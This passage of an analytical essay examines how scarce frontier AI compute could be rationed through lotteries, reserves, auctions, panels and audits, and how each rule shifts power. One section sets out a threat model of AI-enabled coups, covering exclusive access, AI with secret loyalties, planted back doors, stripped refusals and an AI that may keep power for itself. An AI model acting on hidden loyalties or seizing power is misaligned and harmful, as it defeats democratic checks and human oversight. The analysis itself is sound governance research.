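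A lottery can also leave some applicants waiting a long time. If the same six applicants entered every month, each would have about a 9% chance of going six months without a run. Taking turns would give everyone a run within three months. The developer could give losers an extra ticket each month until they win, but then applicants would have a reason to enter before they had a good question, to collect tickets. Extra tickets would also come too late for a hospital in the first week of an epidemic. Unless the developer had kept some capacity in reserve, the hospital would have only a one-in-three chance of a run.

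## Set-asides: reserving capacity for particular users

A set-aside is a share of capacity that an allocator reserves for a named class of applicants, such as hospitals facing an outbreak. The allocator has to decide how large the reserve is, who is eligible, and how to choose among eligible applicants. It can use a lottery, a panel, a queue or even an auction, and it can use a different method for the unreserved capacity.

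Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, define reserves in much the same way and explain why a hospital might prefer them to a single ranking of patients. Many ethicists wanted health workers to have priority for ventilators in a pandemic, because these workers take risks for others and can save more lives once they recover. But if a single ranking puts health workers first, they have priority for every ventilator. Planning groups in Minnesota and New York gave up the idea because there might be no ventilators left for anyone else, including children. With a reserve, a hospital can favour health workers for, say, a fifth of its ventilators and ignore occupation for the rest. An AI developer could similarly rank applicants by urgency for some runs and by scientific merit for others, without deciding how to weigh one against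 the other.

### Why the order of filling matters

Suppose a developer has ten runs and reserves five for universities, which may also compete for the other five. A panel ranks twenty applicants, with universities in the odd ranks and firms in the even ranks.

If the developer fills the reserved runs first, they go to the universities ranked 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The open runs then go to the best remaining applicants, the firms ranked 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The winners are the top ten applicants, the same as with no reserve. If the developer fills the open runs first, applicants 1 to 5 take them, and three of those are universities. The next five universities then take the reserved runs, so universities get eight of the ten runs.

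| Policy | Ranks of winning universities | Ranks of winning firms |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Five reserved, filled first | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Five reserved, filled last | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 4 |
| Eight reserved, filled first | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 4 |

When reserved runs fill first, the strongest universities use them up, although they would have won open runs anyway. Economists call a reserve that fills first a "minimum guarantee" and one that fills last "over and above". In *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), Pathak, Persad and colleagues suggest a minimum guarantee for a group that needs protection against getting too little, and an over-and-above reserve for a group that should get a boost.

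In one example, a hospital has 100 intensive care beds and reserves 20 for essential medical staff. Beds are needed by 80 staff and 120 other patients, and the two groups are equally sick on average. Staff would get 40 beds without a reserve, still 40 if the reserved beds are filled first, and 52 if they are filled last. American states used both orders for Covid-19 vaccines. Massachusetts planned an over-and-above reserve, which is filled last, of 20% for hard-hit areas. Connecticut announced a minimum guarantee, which is filled first, of 25% for vulnerable communities. Connecticut's reserve may have added fewer doses despite its higher percentage.

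For more than a decade, Boston's public schools reserved seats for neighbourhood children with almost no effect. In 1999 the city gave children who lived within walking distance priority for half the seats at each school, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of free choice. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, used families' applications to work out what would have happened under other rules. The priority changed the result for only 3% of applicants to Grade K1, a main entry point to elementary school. The city was filling the reserved seats first. If it had filled them last, 8.2% more children in that grade would have gone to a school in their walk zone. That is nearly three-quarters of the increase possible if neighbourhood priority had applied to every seat.

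*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), the later published version, concludes that changing the order has about as much effect as changing the size of the reserve. After the researchers explained this to Boston, the city could have corrected the order, but it abolished neighbourhood priority instead.

A second cause was the lottery that Boston used to rank children. In *Recommendation on Algorithm Processing*, a presentation to the city, Pathak and Sönmez (2013) pointed out that each child had one lottery number for both kinds of seat. The neighbourhood children still waiting after the reserved seats had filled were those with bad numbers, so they had hardly any chance of an open seat. Pathak and Sönmez recommended alternating between the two kinds of seat and drawing a new number for the open ones. Even without alternating, a new draw would change the outcome of the ten-run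 example. If five universities won the reserved runs by lot, and the developer then held a new draw among the other five universities and the ten firms, universities could expect 6.7 runs in total. A new draw isn't possible when a panel ranks applicants by merit, so the developer has to choose the order in which to fill the reserved and open runs.

The order matters only when the favoured group can win some of the open runs. If all ten universities ranked below all ten firms, they would get five runs in either order and none without the reserve. Poor applicants in an auction are in roughly this position, so a developer can mostly ignore the order if it sells its open runs, but not if it allocates them by panel or lottery.

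A similar problem arises when an applicant is eligible for two reserves. Suppose a developer reserves one run for universities and one for hospitals, and the strongest applicant is a university hospital. The run it takes determines whether the remaining one goes to another hospital or another university. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), which applies its theory to school choice in Chile, proves that under certain conditions, any rule that settles this conflict the same way every time must act as if the reserves had a fixed order. An allocator may therefore be following such an order without ever having discussed it.

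Most people overlook the order in which reserved and open places are filled. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) asked 1,013 Americans to choose between reserve policies and found widespread misunderstanding, which can lead people to support policies that do little for them. People who ignore the order cannot tell a minimum guarantee from extra places. A developer could therefore promise half its runs to universities and win praise for it without giving them any more than they would have had anyway.

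### Civic compute credits and cable television

In August 2026 Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, suggested requiring the largest cloud companies to set aside "civic compute credits" whenever they build a data centre, much as a land developer might have to provide a public park. Nonprofits, local governments and educational institutions would use the credits as they saw fit. Goodman does not specify how large the reserve should be or how to divide it among eligible users. The credits are proposed alongside measures on disclosure and non-discrimination.

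It also leaves open whether a credit would buy time on chips or answers from a model. A company that owns a data centre may not own the best model running there. A charity with a thousand hours on the data centre's chips could run an open model, but would need the developer's permission to run a superhuman one. To cover superhuman AI, the requirement would have to apply to developers as well as data centres.

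Goodman's precedent is the public, educational and government channels on American cable television. In 1972 the FCC ordered large cable systems to provide such channels, but the Supreme Court struck the order down in 1979. In 1984 Congress let cities demand channels in the agreements that let cable companies use their streets, and barred the companies from controlling what people broadcast on the channels. A town that hosts a data centre has a similar bargaining position, since the company needs its land and electricity.

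Cities used the channels to show council meetings and school board hearings. Residents made programmes about local sport, religion and politics, sometimes in languages that commercial stations ignored. In the mid-2000s the Alliance for Community Media, which represents these broadcasters, said they produced about 20,000 hours of new programmes a week. Audiences were mostly small and ratings companies rarely measured them, so the evidence that people used the channels is much stronger than the evidence that the channels improved local democracy.

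Their independence was also fragile. In 1988 Kansas City's council closed its public channel to keep the Ku Klux Klan off it, then restored it the next year after the Klan sued. A city that controls compute credits might similarly be tempted to withdraw them from the budget watchdog.

Besides space on the cable, the channels needed studios, cameras and training. Cities could charge cable companies up to 5% of their revenue, and some spent part of the money on these needs. When state laws took over the cities' agreements with cable companies in the 2000s, some of that support disappeared. Los Angeles lost its public-access studios at the start of 2009. A small charity with compute credits would likewise need somebody who knows how to direct thousands of agents. Reserved channels also became less valuable as viewers left cable, and credits for a particular kind of chip would lose much of their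 value once the best models needed newer machines.

### Public research computing

Governments already reserve computing power for researchers. The largest American effort, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. GovExec (2026) reported in September that NAIRR was becoming a permanent programme. The National Science Foundation counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far.

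The foundation is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That money covers training, coordination and a website for applicants, while federal agencies, universities and companies contribute the computing. A separate NSF programme, announced in August, offers $100 million for state and regional AI hubs. For comparison, Willison estimated that the Navier–Stokes work alone cost $6.5 million.

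Early slides from the NAIRR Pilot list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. They also show 80% of partners' resources in use, which suggests that some capacity stood idle while researchers waited. But some requests may still have been under review, or may have needed a kind of machine that was not idle.

Researchers who use Nvidia's contribution get at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). Four machines normally have 32 chips, which could generate between 12 billion and 490 billion tokens in a month at the speeds Epoch AI estimated for the newest chips and a large open model. The Navier–Stokes proof took 130 billion tokens. One project's share is large enough for serious work, but only with a model that researchers can install themselves. The best of those models are some months behind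 the leading developers' models. When the pilot began, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for its own models. Shared among every project that wanted them, those credits would not have paid for a sixth of the Navier–Stokes work.

New York has its own version, Empire AI, which gives the state's universities and research institutes a shared computing centre in Buffalo. It began in 2024 with more than $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state. At Willison's prices, $400 million would pay for about 60 runs like the Navier–Stokes one, although a computing centre also serves many smaller projects for years.

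Britain's AI Research Resource is expanding faster than NAIRR. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a £250 million first stage, with supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol, and a government promise of more than £1 billion to help make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. Both programs mainly reserve computers, so their users would still depend on a developer for access to the most capable systems.

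### Data centres in return for access

Leicht proposes a set-aside for whole countries. An American ally would offer developers or cloud companies favourable terms, such as cheap electricity, for building data centres on its territory. In return, the companies would sign contracts promising to always provide the ally with their most capable AI.

The host country could enforce such a promise by cutting off the power if the company broke it, leaving the company with an expensive building it couldn't use. Leicht expects that if the US government ordered the company to restrict access, the industry would lobby hard against the order to protect its foreign investments. The discount would have to be large enough to compensate companies for these risks, and Leicht is optimistic that many would accept while they are desperate for more computing power.

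The threat to cut the power works best before a crisis. Carrying it out would also hurt the host, which would lose the data centre's tax revenue and perhaps its only local source of AI. The company could ship many of the chips elsewhere, though not the building or the power equipment. A contract with a company also cannot bind the US government, whose June order to Anthropic shows that the political risk is real.

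A promise of access to the most capable AI also does not specify a quantity, so in a shortage the company could keep its word by giving the host country one run a year. The contract would need to fix a number of runs or a share of capacity, and the country would then need its own rule for choosing among its hospitals, firms and ministries. Poor countries with unreliable electricity have little to offer in such a deal, and they include many of the places where a malaria vaccine would do the most good.

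### Lobbying, idle runs and small shares

Once an allocator publishes a list of eligible groups, every group left off has a reason to lobby for a reserve. If universities have one, hospitals and small firms will want one too, and granting every request would leave no runs open to everyone else. But a single ranking of all groups also attracts lobbying, and a group that gets to the top has priority for every run. A reserve limits that priority to the runs set aside for the group.

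An allocator with many reserves may be unable to predict whom a change in the order of filling them will help, which is a technical reason to keep the list short. Under the conditions Pathak and colleagues set for their medical reserves, filling a group's reserve later never reduces the number of its members who are served when there are at most five categories, counting the open one. They construct a case with six categories in which it does.

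Lobbyists might gain more by changing the order in which reserved and open runs are filled than by changing the size of the reserve. In the ten-run example, filling the reserved runs last instead of first gives universities three more runs, while the announced reserve stays at half. A simple safeguard is to publish the rank of the last winner in each category, as many reserve systems do. When the reserved runs are filled first, the last university to win one is ranked 9 and the last firm to win an open run is ranked 10. The reserved runs were slightly harder to get than the open ones, which shows that the reserve did not help. When the reserved runs are filled last, the last reserved winner is ranked 15 and the last open winner is ranked 5.

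An allocator can also define eligibility so that people qualify by doing something useful. Pathak and colleagues suggest a small medical reserve for people who have helped save others, for example by donating a kidney to a stranger. A developer could reserve a run for teams that published everything they learned from their last run.

Reserves may also sit idle while others wait. Zachariadis and colleagues found that British research computing usually charges users for the time they reserve, whether or not the machines do useful work, which rewards asking for too much. One answer is a soft reserve, the economists' term for giving a group first claim but letting others take what it leaves. A hard reserve excludes everyone else even if nobody eligible applies. American cable law uses something like a soft reserve. Cities must set rules that let the cable company use an empty public channel and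 rules for when it must give the channel back.

Reserved capacity that is given away too readily may be hard to recover. In 1952 the FCC reserved 242 television channels for education, and by 1960 only about fifty stations were on the air. If the commission had given the empty channels to commercial stations, it would have struggled to get them back for public television, which later used many of them. AI runs are easier to lend, because a firm that borrows an unused run this month has no claim on next month's. But the developer should not control both the application process and the unused runs, because it could then make applying so awkward that most of the reserve came back to it.

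An emergency reserve has to be available at short notice, so lending it out for whole runs can defeat its purpose. The developer can instead use the idle chips for work that can be paused, such as the mathematician's proof, and pause it when a hospital needs them. The mathematician loses some days but keeps the progress so far.

A reserve may still be too small for even one serious run. OpenAI's academic seats help many researchers with daily work, but none includes 10,000 agents. Dividing a reserve equally among its members would make the problem worse, so the developer should keep it whole. A leading company that could host 180 to 900 runs of the Navier–Stokes size at once could fit two to nine of them into 1% of its capacity, and universities could draw lots for them. A developer that can carry out only two runs a month would have to save up a 5% reserve for ten months to grant one run.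 A mathematician might be able to wait that long, but the delay would make an emergency reserve of that size nearly useless.

### One run auctioned and one drawn

Suppose the developer in the shared example auctions one run and reserves the other for applicants who cannot compete on price. The malaria institute, the budget watchdog and the mathematician enter a lottery with equal odds for the reserved run. The expected benefit of that run is (10 + 6 + 3) / 3, or about 6.3. The hedge fund wins the auction and its run adds a benefit of 1, for an expected total of about 7.3.

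That is better than the 5 points from auctioning both runs, but worse than the 10.7 from drawing lots for both. The reserve replaces the ministry's run, worth 4, with one worth 6.3 on average, and the fund still gets its run. It makes no difference whether the reserved run or the auctioned run is filled first, because none of the three could have won the auction.

With only one run for sale, the fund pays $40 million for it instead of $30 million, so the developer's revenue falls by just a third, from $60 million to $40 million.

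If a panel gave the reserved run to the malaria institute, instead of a draw deciding who gets it, the total would rise to 11 at no further cost to the developer. Limiting the auction for the open run to applicants who would publish or patent their results would help more. The drug company would win that auction, and the expected total would be about 14.3 even with a draw for the reserved run. But the drug company would then face no serious rival and would pay at most $500,000 unless the developer set a minimum price.

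## How each rule shifts power

If a developer auctions the two runs in the shared example, the hedge fund and the defence ministry get answers that the other four applicants cannot. The developer gains some power too, because it decides how many runs to sell and whom else to serve. Since the work happens on its chips, it can also see which shares the fund is asking about and which networks worry the ministry.

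American railways once tried to sell a similar bundle. Ida Tarbell's *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904) describes their contract of January 1872 with the South Improvement Company, a group of oil refiners. The refiners would pay less than their competitors to ship oil and would receive part of what the competitors paid. The railways would also send them daily records of everybody else's shipments, so they could work out where their rivals were selling. Oil producers refused to supply the group, and the deal collapsed within months.

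### Buying, deciding and seeing

| Rule | Who can buy access | Who decides | What the allocator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | The highest bidders | The developer, through the number of runs and any minimum price | Every bid |
| Vouchers | Everyone a little, and the rich much more if resale is legal | Whoever issues the vouchers and sets their size | Possibly how each holder spends them |
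| Executives' decision | Valued customers, indirectly | Executives | Whatever applicants tell them |
| Officials or a panel | Nobody openly, though lobbying costs money | Officials or panel members | Full proposals |
| Queue | Anyone who can pay for priority or extra accounts | Whoever sets the caps and tiers | Who asked, and when |
| Lottery | Nobody, under an effective ban on resale | Whoever writes the entry test | The facts needed for the test |
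| Set-aside | Nobody, for reserved runs without an auction | Whoever lists the eligible groups | Proof of eligibility |

An auction gives the rich a great deal of power and the allocator little say over individual applicants. A panel gives the allocator much more say and the rich much less power. A lottery with a short entry test limits the power of both, which is a better argument for it than its modest score on total benefit.

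The rules differ less in what they reveal about users' work. The developer runs the model under every rule, so it can normally read users' questions. A panel adds more readers, and the experts best able to judge a proposal for a new drug may be working on a similar drug themselves. Even a bid without a proposal can reveal something. If a drug company that usually bids $5 million bids $40 million, a competitor who hears of it can guess that the company has found a promising compound.

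Governments also want early access to new models. Leicht suggests that an intelligence agency that keeps a secret list of software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it could use those flaws before anyone repaired them. An agency that also controlled the model's release could delay the repairs.

### How a small lead can grow

Suppose two rival firms compete each month for a single run. One starts with a budget of 110 and the other with 100, and each win raises the winner's budget by 20%. If the richer firm always wins, and we ignore the price it pays, its budget after five rounds is 110 × 1.2⁵, or about 274, while the other firm's is still 100.

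If a fair draw decides instead, each firm has an even chance of winning each round, and its budget grows by an average of 10% a round. After five rounds, their expected budgets are about 177 (110 × 1.1⁵) and 161 (100 × 1.1⁵), so the richer firm's is still 1.1 times the other's.

Averages don't show how much the result of a lottery depends on luck, though. Most often, one firm wins three of the five rounds and the other wins two, which leaves the firm that started richer either 32% ahead or 8% behind. One time in sixteen, the same firm wins all five. A lottery can therefore also produce a dominant firm, but the early lead doesn't determine which one, and the firm that started poorer finishes ahead half the time. Taking turns removes the luck and restores the original ratio after every second round.

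A lead can grow even when access isn't sold. If a panel awards computing time and prefers applicants whose earlier runs succeeded, the first winner has an advantage in every later round.

The result depends heavily on the price. In the first round, a run is worth 22 to the richer firm and 20 to the other. If each bids what the run is worth to it and the winner pays the highest losing bid, the richer firm pays 20 and gains only 2. After five such rounds it has about 125, not the 274 it would have if runs were free, and the developer has collected 100. An auction between close rivals passes most of the gain to the seller. The richer firm would pull away quickly only if it had no close rival to push up the price.

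The model also leaves out diminishing returns. If each win added a fixed 20, the richer firm would end with 210 before paying for its runs. The loser can also learn from the winner's published results. If it learns enough from each one to grow by 10%, it reaches 161, and the winner ends up 1.7 times as rich instead of 2.7 times. Falling costs and competing developers would narrow the gap further.

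Other omissions make the model understate the leader's advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country or company at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favour. If growth speeds up as a group gets richer, the leader also pulls further ahead even when both groups follow the same growth path, because it reaches faster growth sooner.

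### Could exclusive access help a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them, or build AI systems with secret loyalties. The route most relevant to rationing is exclusive access, in which only a few senior people can use superhuman AI.

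One argument that exclusive access is dangerous starts from the claim that seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation, so enough refusals could stop an attempt. AI that did the work of soldiers and civil servants would remove this protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that plotters could take control of automated armies through back doors or through instructions that insiders had planted. But armies and ministries still consist mostly of people, and software can't physically occupy a parliament. The danger of exclusive access therefore depends partly on how far governments automate their own forces.

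The plotters would also need to keep the AI to themselves, which would be difficult on current evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

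Neither fact is fully reassuring. Epoch AI's May analysis illustrates a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than everyone else, and hold about 80% within five years. A four-month lead could also be a big advantage if AI sped up its own development. And when a model is expensive to run, its developer could publish it and still be the only one with enough chips to run 10,000 copies on one problem.

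Whoever has exclusive access then has to turn it into control. Davidson and his co-authors suggest this could happen through weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. The public evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because Claude Mythos Preview could already exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without help. It is much weaker for persuading a whole population or out-planning a state. Defenders with slightly worse models but far more computers might also resist successfully.

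People who want to use AI to stage a coup also need the AI to cooperate. Developers train their models to refuse seriously harmful requests, but people who control the training can remove those refusals or keep a version without them. A bigger obstacle is that an AI willing to overthrow a government might not hand power to the people who asked it to. That should make a coup less attractive to plotters, though it would not make the outcome better for everyone else.

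The last condition is that nobody stops them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company where an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to its unreleased model. Some of them gradually start using it for personal ends because no oversight prevents it. At a company today, many engineers could notice a huge unexplained job running on the chips, and some would probably speak up. That safeguard weakens as AI agents take over the engineers' work.

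If each of these five premises had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. These odds are invented, but a 3% chance of losing a democracy would justify spending a good deal on prevention. Some measures are cheap, such as requiring two people from different departments to approve any very large internal run.

### The dangers of wide access

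Giving everyone access would prevent exclusive access, but it would create other dangers. Leicht writes that a capable model might help criminals carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, so developers prefer to let defenders use it first. Wide access also helps competitors copy a model by training their own on its answers. Leicht says this partly explains how some Chinese developers stay only six to nine months behind.

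Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack. A group of 10,000 vetted users would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such person, while a billion users would include about a thousand. But an attacker with an ordinary allowance could not start a run of 10,000 agents, so scarcity limits the worst misuse by individuals. Giving everyone small amounts of access is therefore less risky than giving everyone whole runs.

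Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several independent parties, rather than keep them secret or give everyone access, and that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. A legislature, a court and a rival company could then check the advice the executive gets from its AI. In the shared example, the budget watchdog's score of 6 may understate its claim to computing power, because part of the value of its run is that the watchdog could contradict the government.

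Sharing access among several parties works only if they are independent. If one official can cut them all off at once, that official still has exclusive access whenever it matters.

### How much computing power developers keep

Auctions, lotteries and panels apply only to the computing power that a developer offers to others, which is probably the smaller part. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third went to serving customers.

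The customers' share may have been higher before. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Inference would then be 40% of the total, though the two sources may not categorize spending in the same way. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less computing for customers, because Anthropic's total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

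Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final training of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, data generation and other research. A company could postpone many such experiments to serve an urgent customer without abandoning a half-trained model.

Customers are somewhat better protected when they use a model through another company's cloud. Epoch AI points out that the developer may lack operational control over those chips and so be unable to move them to research. It estimates that this kind of use took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

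If the two runs in the shared example use a third of the developer's compute, the whole fleet could carry out six, one for each applicant. The total benefit would be 32, compared with 18 for the best possible choice of two. The applicants would then lose 14 points this month because of the developer's decision about its own research, more than the 13 they lose when an auction, rather than a perfect panel, picks the winners. A lottery among the applicants can't change that decision because the developer isn't an entrant, and if the developer bid in its own auction, it would be paying itself.

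Outsiders also gain from the research, which makes later runs cheaper and more capable. A developer that stopped while its competitors continued would soon have an inferior system to sell. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to rivals if that fails, and that it won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely, which would let a few people decide how much computing power customers get.

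Only a rule about total compute would bind the developer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such rules, including minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. The American think tank IFP would encourage companies to move compute from automated AI research to serving users once that research passed a risk threshold. Both proposals aim to make AI development safer, and better access for outsiders would be a side effect.

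The effect could be large. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which research to improve AI falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. A developer that could offer two runs before could then offer five. Meta's promise to commit the "significant majority" of its compute to people's own goals would go further, but no outsider can currently check it.

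Safety policy might also take compute away from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that wants more safety research and can take the compute from either customers or research that makes AI more capable. Taking it from capability research delays better models. If those models would benefit customers enough, customers lose less by giving up some service now. Which option is better for customers depends on the model's assumptions, but a safety rule doesn't guarantee anyone outside the company a larger share of compute.

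### Can outsiders audit the use of compute?

Any rule about a developer's total compute requires a trustworthy record of how that compute is used. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how to produce one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The developer logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, user, chip type and, for most jobs, the model. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not, and the developer estimates how many chips sat idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor checks the result.

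*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the auditor must establish both that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that the company is not using other chips the auditor cannot see. A company could cheat by renting computers elsewhere or by labelling ordinary research as safety work.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company under strong pressure to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures, but they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail, so the 6% is best read as a target. If the 6% refers to total compute, auditors could detect a company that spent 60% on research after promising 20%, but not favouritism. A developer able to host 180 to 900 runs the size of the Navier–Stokes effort could hide 11 to 54 of them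 within that margin.

Other assessments differ mainly because they concern different tasks. A United Nations brief (2025) states that outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, how a company divides its compute between training and inference. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. But that survey concerns treaties between countries with reasons to cheat. An accountant who has the company's cooperation and the power to interview its staff needs much less from those tools.

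Penalties for false statements would help. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear eventually in financial disclosures, where a lie has legal consequences, and the best public figures on Anthropic come from a securities filing. The company has also begun to report its compute allocation voluntarily. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

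The published categories are too broad for rationing, since "serving customers" covers both the malaria institute and the hedge fund. But the underlying log identifies each customer's account, so an auditor could check that lottery winners received their runs and that nobody else received one. The developer could publish how many runs it granted under each rule, including those it kept for itself, without naming anyone.

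### Keeping questions private

An audit log gives its readers a new way to see what other people ask the AI. In Dean and Larsen's design, the log holds the text of customers' exchanges unless the developer has agreed with the customer not to retain it. An auditor checking whether the malaria institute got its run needs only the account, the time and the chip-hours, and should receive nothing else.

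It is harder to restrict what the developer itself can see. The developer can promise not to store questions, and can bar staff who handle customers' data from working on competing products. Such promises matter most to customers whose field the developer might enter, as Buckmaster's question about his private Codex material illustrated. Confidential computing gives stronger protection, because the chip encrypts data so that the people who operate the machine cannot read it. Nvidia has built this into its data-centre chips for several years.

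Privacy weakens some other safeguards. A developer that can't read the questions can't easily spot an attack on a hospital or tell whether a lottery winner is secretly running the hedge fund's question. An automated monitor inside the encrypted system could report only suspected violations, but customers would have to trust whoever wrote it. With two runs a month, it would be simpler to have an independent inspector, bound to secrecy, read the questions.

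### Equal terms and appeals

Goodman wants to borrow from the law on railways and telephone networks, which often requires a company to act as a common carrier, serving all customers on the same terms. In support, Goodman cites the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who generally wanted government to leave communication alone but accepted in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) that free speech might require regulating the networks that carry it.

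A developer with two runs and six applicants cannot fulfil a duty to serve everyone, but a regulator can require it to publish its rule and apply it equally to competitors, critics and friends. Google would then have had to explain how it decided on Meta's cap. This requirement would limit the developer's power to decide who gets a run, but not the power of wealthy applicants to buy one. It would not help the malaria institute in an auction, because the $30 million price would be the same for everyone.

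Appeals also work better under some rules than others. An auction or a lottery leaves little to dispute beyond the arithmetic, the draw and the applicant's eligibility. A panel's verdict is open to much more argument, and a complete second review would often reach a different result even if the first panel had made no mistake. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted. If every rejected applicant could demand a new panel, the results of appeals would depend heavily on chance, and legal fees would be high. It makes more sense to limit appeals to errors of fact, conflicts of interest and breaches of procedure.

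Winning an appeal also doesn't help once the runs are over. The developer could promise winners the next available run, which would be enough for the mathematician but not for a hospital in an epidemic. Emergency appeals need a reviewer who can decide within hours.

### Separating the allocator from the users

A developer that hands out runs while wanting them for itself has a conflict of interest, even if it treats all outsiders equally. American electricity regulation offers a precedent. Many utilities owned both power stations and the transmission lines that competing stations needed. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order No. 888 required them to open the lines to competitors and to follow the same published terms when using the lines for their own wholesale sales. A companion order made the utilities' traders get information about the lines from the same public source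 as everyone else.

Three years later, in Order No. 2000, the commission concluded that opportunities for discrimination remained. It encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent regional bodies, which now run the grid in much of the country. Utilities that did so could still own the lines and earn money from them, but they no longer decided whose electricity went first.

The mildest version for AI would require a developer to send its own teams' requests for very large runs through the same office as outsiders' requests, and to publish how often its teams' requests were approved. A stronger version would give an independent body control over a fixed share of the compute. That body would need staff who understand the models, and many of those people have worked for the developers or hope to. It would also know far less than the developer about which runs were likely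 to succeed, so its decisions might be slower and sometimes worse.

A government would not be independent if its own defence ministry were applying for access. The ministry would have to apply to people the government could not dismiss for refusing it.
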